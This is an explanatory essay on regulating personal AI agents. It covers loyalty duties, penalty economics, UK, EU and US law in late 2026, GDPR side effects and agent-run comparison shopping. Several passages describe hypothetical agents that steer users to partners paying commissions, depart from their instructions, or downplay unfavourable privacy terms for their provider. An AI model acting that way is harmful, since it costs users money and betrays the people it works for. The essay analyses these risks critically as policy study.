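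Open protocols make it easier to connect a new agent to the services the old one used. Of the 22 companies Kochar and colleagues examined, 16 used MCP in their own products and five used A2A. But neither protocol transfers the old agent's memory, and both do little to protect the user. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Anthropic released MCP without built-in authorisation, and authorisation is still optional. A rule that made agents easier to connect without improving these protections could help users switch but weaken their control over their data.

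### Making disloyalty expensive

Labels and portability depend on customers noticing a problem, but a duty of loyalty applies even if they don't. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose one for developers and the companies that deploy agents, starting in sectors such as finance and healthcare. These companies would have to disclose conflicts of interest and could not seriously harm users by steering them towards the companies' partners. They would need users' informed consent to use an agent's data for anything but the task, and explicit approval for certain high-stakes actions.

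Lawyers and doctors already owe similar duties, but a client is more likely to learn what a lawyer did. The traveller who pays $50 too much for a room may never find out, and wouldn't sue over $50 anyway. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore don't want to rely on private lawsuits. They would also make developers report incidents, including serious departures from a user's instructions, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

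The size of the penalty would matter less than the chance of being caught. In the earlier example, the developer earned about $20 extra by choosing the hotel that paid a 10% commission. If it did this 100,000 times, it would gain $2 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make disloyalty unprofitable on average. If regular test bookings raised the chance to one in two, the penalty would only have to exceed $4 million.

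Liability can also change the decision about whether to protect everyone. In an earlier example, a protection cost $500 a month for 1,000 users and had to win or keep 143 of them to break even if nobody paid extra. If leaving it out also carried a 10% chance each year of a $30,000 penalty, the penalty would average $250 a month, which would halve the number of users needed to about 71. The developer would have a reason to build the protection even if few customers chose the agent because of it.

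Rules on defaults would reach the most people, since most never change a setting. If the law required every developer to turn off training on consumers' conversations by default, none would lose ground by going first. But developers could still ask for consent on the sign-up screen, and the cookie experiment suggests that many people would agree even to a neutral request. Kochar and colleagues would require proof that people understood what they were agreeing to. That is a much higher standard than a click, and developers and hurried customers would probably dislike it.

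Like Anthropic, Genasci Smith and colleagues reject a rule that people must approve every action, because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The EU has the most law that already applies, though little of it deals with agents directly. The GDPR requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each purpose. The Digital Markets Act bans the largest designated platforms from favouring their own products. The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended use. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that this misses harms such as an agent quietly favouring products whose sellers pay its operator a commission.

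A new EU directive on defective products extends liability to software and its updates, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic analysis of AI agents, calls it the most advanced regulatory attempt so far to settle who is responsible for such systems. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not purely financial losses. A developer might therefore be liable if its agent deleted a traveller's photos, but would not be if the agent booked the wrong flight.

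British regulators have been trying to apply existing law before agents become common. On 30 October the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, which cooperate through a forum called the DRCF, issued a joint statement on how current rules apply to personal agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). On 16 November the DRCF wrote to ministers, setting out what the regulators expect of developers (DRCF, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes the DRCF's complaint in that letter that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore also criticises the government for not saying how agents may use public services on citizens' behalf.

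The data protection regulator, the ICO, has been the most specific about user control. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* summarises the ICO's advice to let users choose which tools and databases an agent can reach, and to consider requiring human approval before it accesses personal information. The advice about tools seems more promising, given approval fatigue. Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (October 2026) reported that ten AI developers had changed their data practices after the ICO's scrutiny. The ICO's report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), includes meaningful user choice among its expectations for companies using language models and agents.

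Meta's launch of Muse in the UK that month tested this approach. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), ICO chief executive Paul Arnold said the ICO had told Meta before the launch that people must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. It also revised Muse's terms in talks with the competition regulator, the CMA, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), though the CMA didn't say which clauses had changed. Private talks can fix a bad term before anyone agrees to it, but they don't help consumers compare Muse with its rivals.

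The UK's financial regulator has warned that calling a product "technology" doesn't exempt it from financial rules. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports that developers must assess whether their agents give financial advice or provide payment services. Agents that do either may face stricter duties well before any general law on loyalty takes effect.

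The US has no general federal law on agents. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft in August, when Genasci Smith and colleagues described it. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the 2024 cases they cite concerned exaggerated claims about what AI could do, not agents that favoured their providers.

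State law is uneven. Colorado repealed its broad AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one. But California's privacy law already forbids companies from retaliating against customers who use their rights, such as by refusing them service.

### When privacy law helps the largest firms

Rules that strengthen user control can also remove some of the competitors expected to offer it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these companies by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

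The effect on apps looked worse. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of apps to leave the store and the number of new apps fell by half. They estimated that the GDPR would reduce the value people got from apps by about a third in the long run.

Many compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. A legal bill of $200,000 comes to 20 cents per user for an agent developer with a million users, and $20 per user for one with 10,000. Large companies may also find it easier to get consent, because people already know them.

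Defenders of the law can fairly reply that these studies measure its harms but not its benefits to privacy. Some of the apps that left may have depended on data people never wanted to give. The increase in concentration that Johnson and colleagues found had also faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinised most closely. The fall in new apps is still hard to dismiss, because nobody knows in advance which small app will become popular. A rule that discourages thousands of unpromising apps will probably discourage a few good ones too.

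For agents, the risk depends on the rule. A small developer could probably honour a standard refusal signal cheaply, especially if the protocols supported it, but would find an annual audit much harder to afford. Lawmakers could start audits with the largest developers, but a small developer's agent can also read a whole inbox, and a leak from it would be no less harmful to the person whose data it exposed.

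### Could agents repair the market themselves?

If people don't read terms or compare providers, perhaps their agents could do it for them. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make searching far easier and to resist many of the sales tactics that work on people. They also expect people to use agents to test and choose other agents. A traveller could ask an agent to read the terms of ten rival providers, find those that don't train on customers' inboxes, and move the account to one of them.

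This would address the hidden data collection described earlier, which earned a developer $4 from each unaware user and which an aware user could avoid with $1 worth of effort. Suppose four in five users had agents that avoided it without any effort from the user. The developer would then earn an average of 80 cents per user by hiding the collection and 20 cents by disclosing it, because the agents would avoid disclosed collection too. The developer would still earn more by hiding it, but would gain much less from doing so.

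*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a similar market, in which language models played 200 people renting cars from six companies. The contracts included an add-on of up to $12 that renters paid unless they cancelled it online in time. Renters without an assistant cancelled in time on 36% of rentals, compared with 97% for renters whose assistant could cancel for them. Renters whose assistant only gave advice cancelled in time on 93%, so they mainly needed a concrete plan and a reminder.

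Assistants would have saved their users $13.70 a day if the companies hadn't responded, but the companies raised their rental rates, which reduced the saving to $8.70. Some of the saving was unrelated to fees, because renters without an assistant sometimes failed to book a car and had to take taxis. Huang and Xiao detected no change in what people without assistants spent. Those people also paid higher rental rates, but the companies charged them the add-on less often.

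Real people would probably read the small print much less often than the simulated renters, who read it on more than 80% of days. The human shoppers Huang and Xiao cite opened a licence agreement between 0.1% and 1% of the time. The simulated market is also an easy case, because an assistant can check the bill to see whether a rental company has charged for an add-on. It has no way to check whether a rival agent's developer has kept the traveller's messages.

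Companies can also make agents' work harder. When cancelling required a phone call, assisted renters cancelled in time on no more than 13% of rentals. Shahidi and colleagues note that economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences for the same product, but sellers found new ways to confuse shoppers. Sellers might now target agents too, and companies already try to shape web pages so that language models will recommend them.

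Who provides the comparing agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent is convenient and may know more about the products, but it can steer people towards what the platform wants to sell. An independent agent is easier to take elsewhere, but platforms can restrict its access, as Amazon did to Muse.

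Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, apply this objection to agents that would read privacy terms and refuse bad ones. They expect companies that depend on data to offer free agents of their own, so people would rely on the companies that wrote the privacy policies to review them. These agents could play down the risks of unfavourable terms or collect data while explaining them, and app stores could rank lenient agents above strict ones.

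A traveller could ask both Muse and Claude which one protects an inbox better. Each developer has an interest in exposing the other's faults, so a disagreement would at least show the traveller what to check. But neither developer has much reason to disclose a practice they share. If both companies trained on conversations by default, two biased agents could agree that this was normal.

Pasquale and Carter suggest licensing these agents, making their providers disclose conflicts of interest, or placing them under a duty of loyalty. They also want the law to make companies accept an agent that a customer has authorised. But they worry that even a loyal agent could sell its user's data for a small discount because that user wanted the money, and that millions of such deals could give a company information worth far more than it paid. As a starting point, they propose requiring companies to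 pay people about two thirds of their data's value, though they accept that working out this value would cause arguments.

Their preferred suppliers include non-profits such as Consumer Reports, and they suggest that governments could build or subsidise agents. Either could spread the cost of checking terms over more people than a large employer can. With a million users, the $3,000 legal review in the earlier example would cost 0.3 cents per user. Running the agent would cost much more than that, so a non-profit would probably need donations or public money to offer it free.
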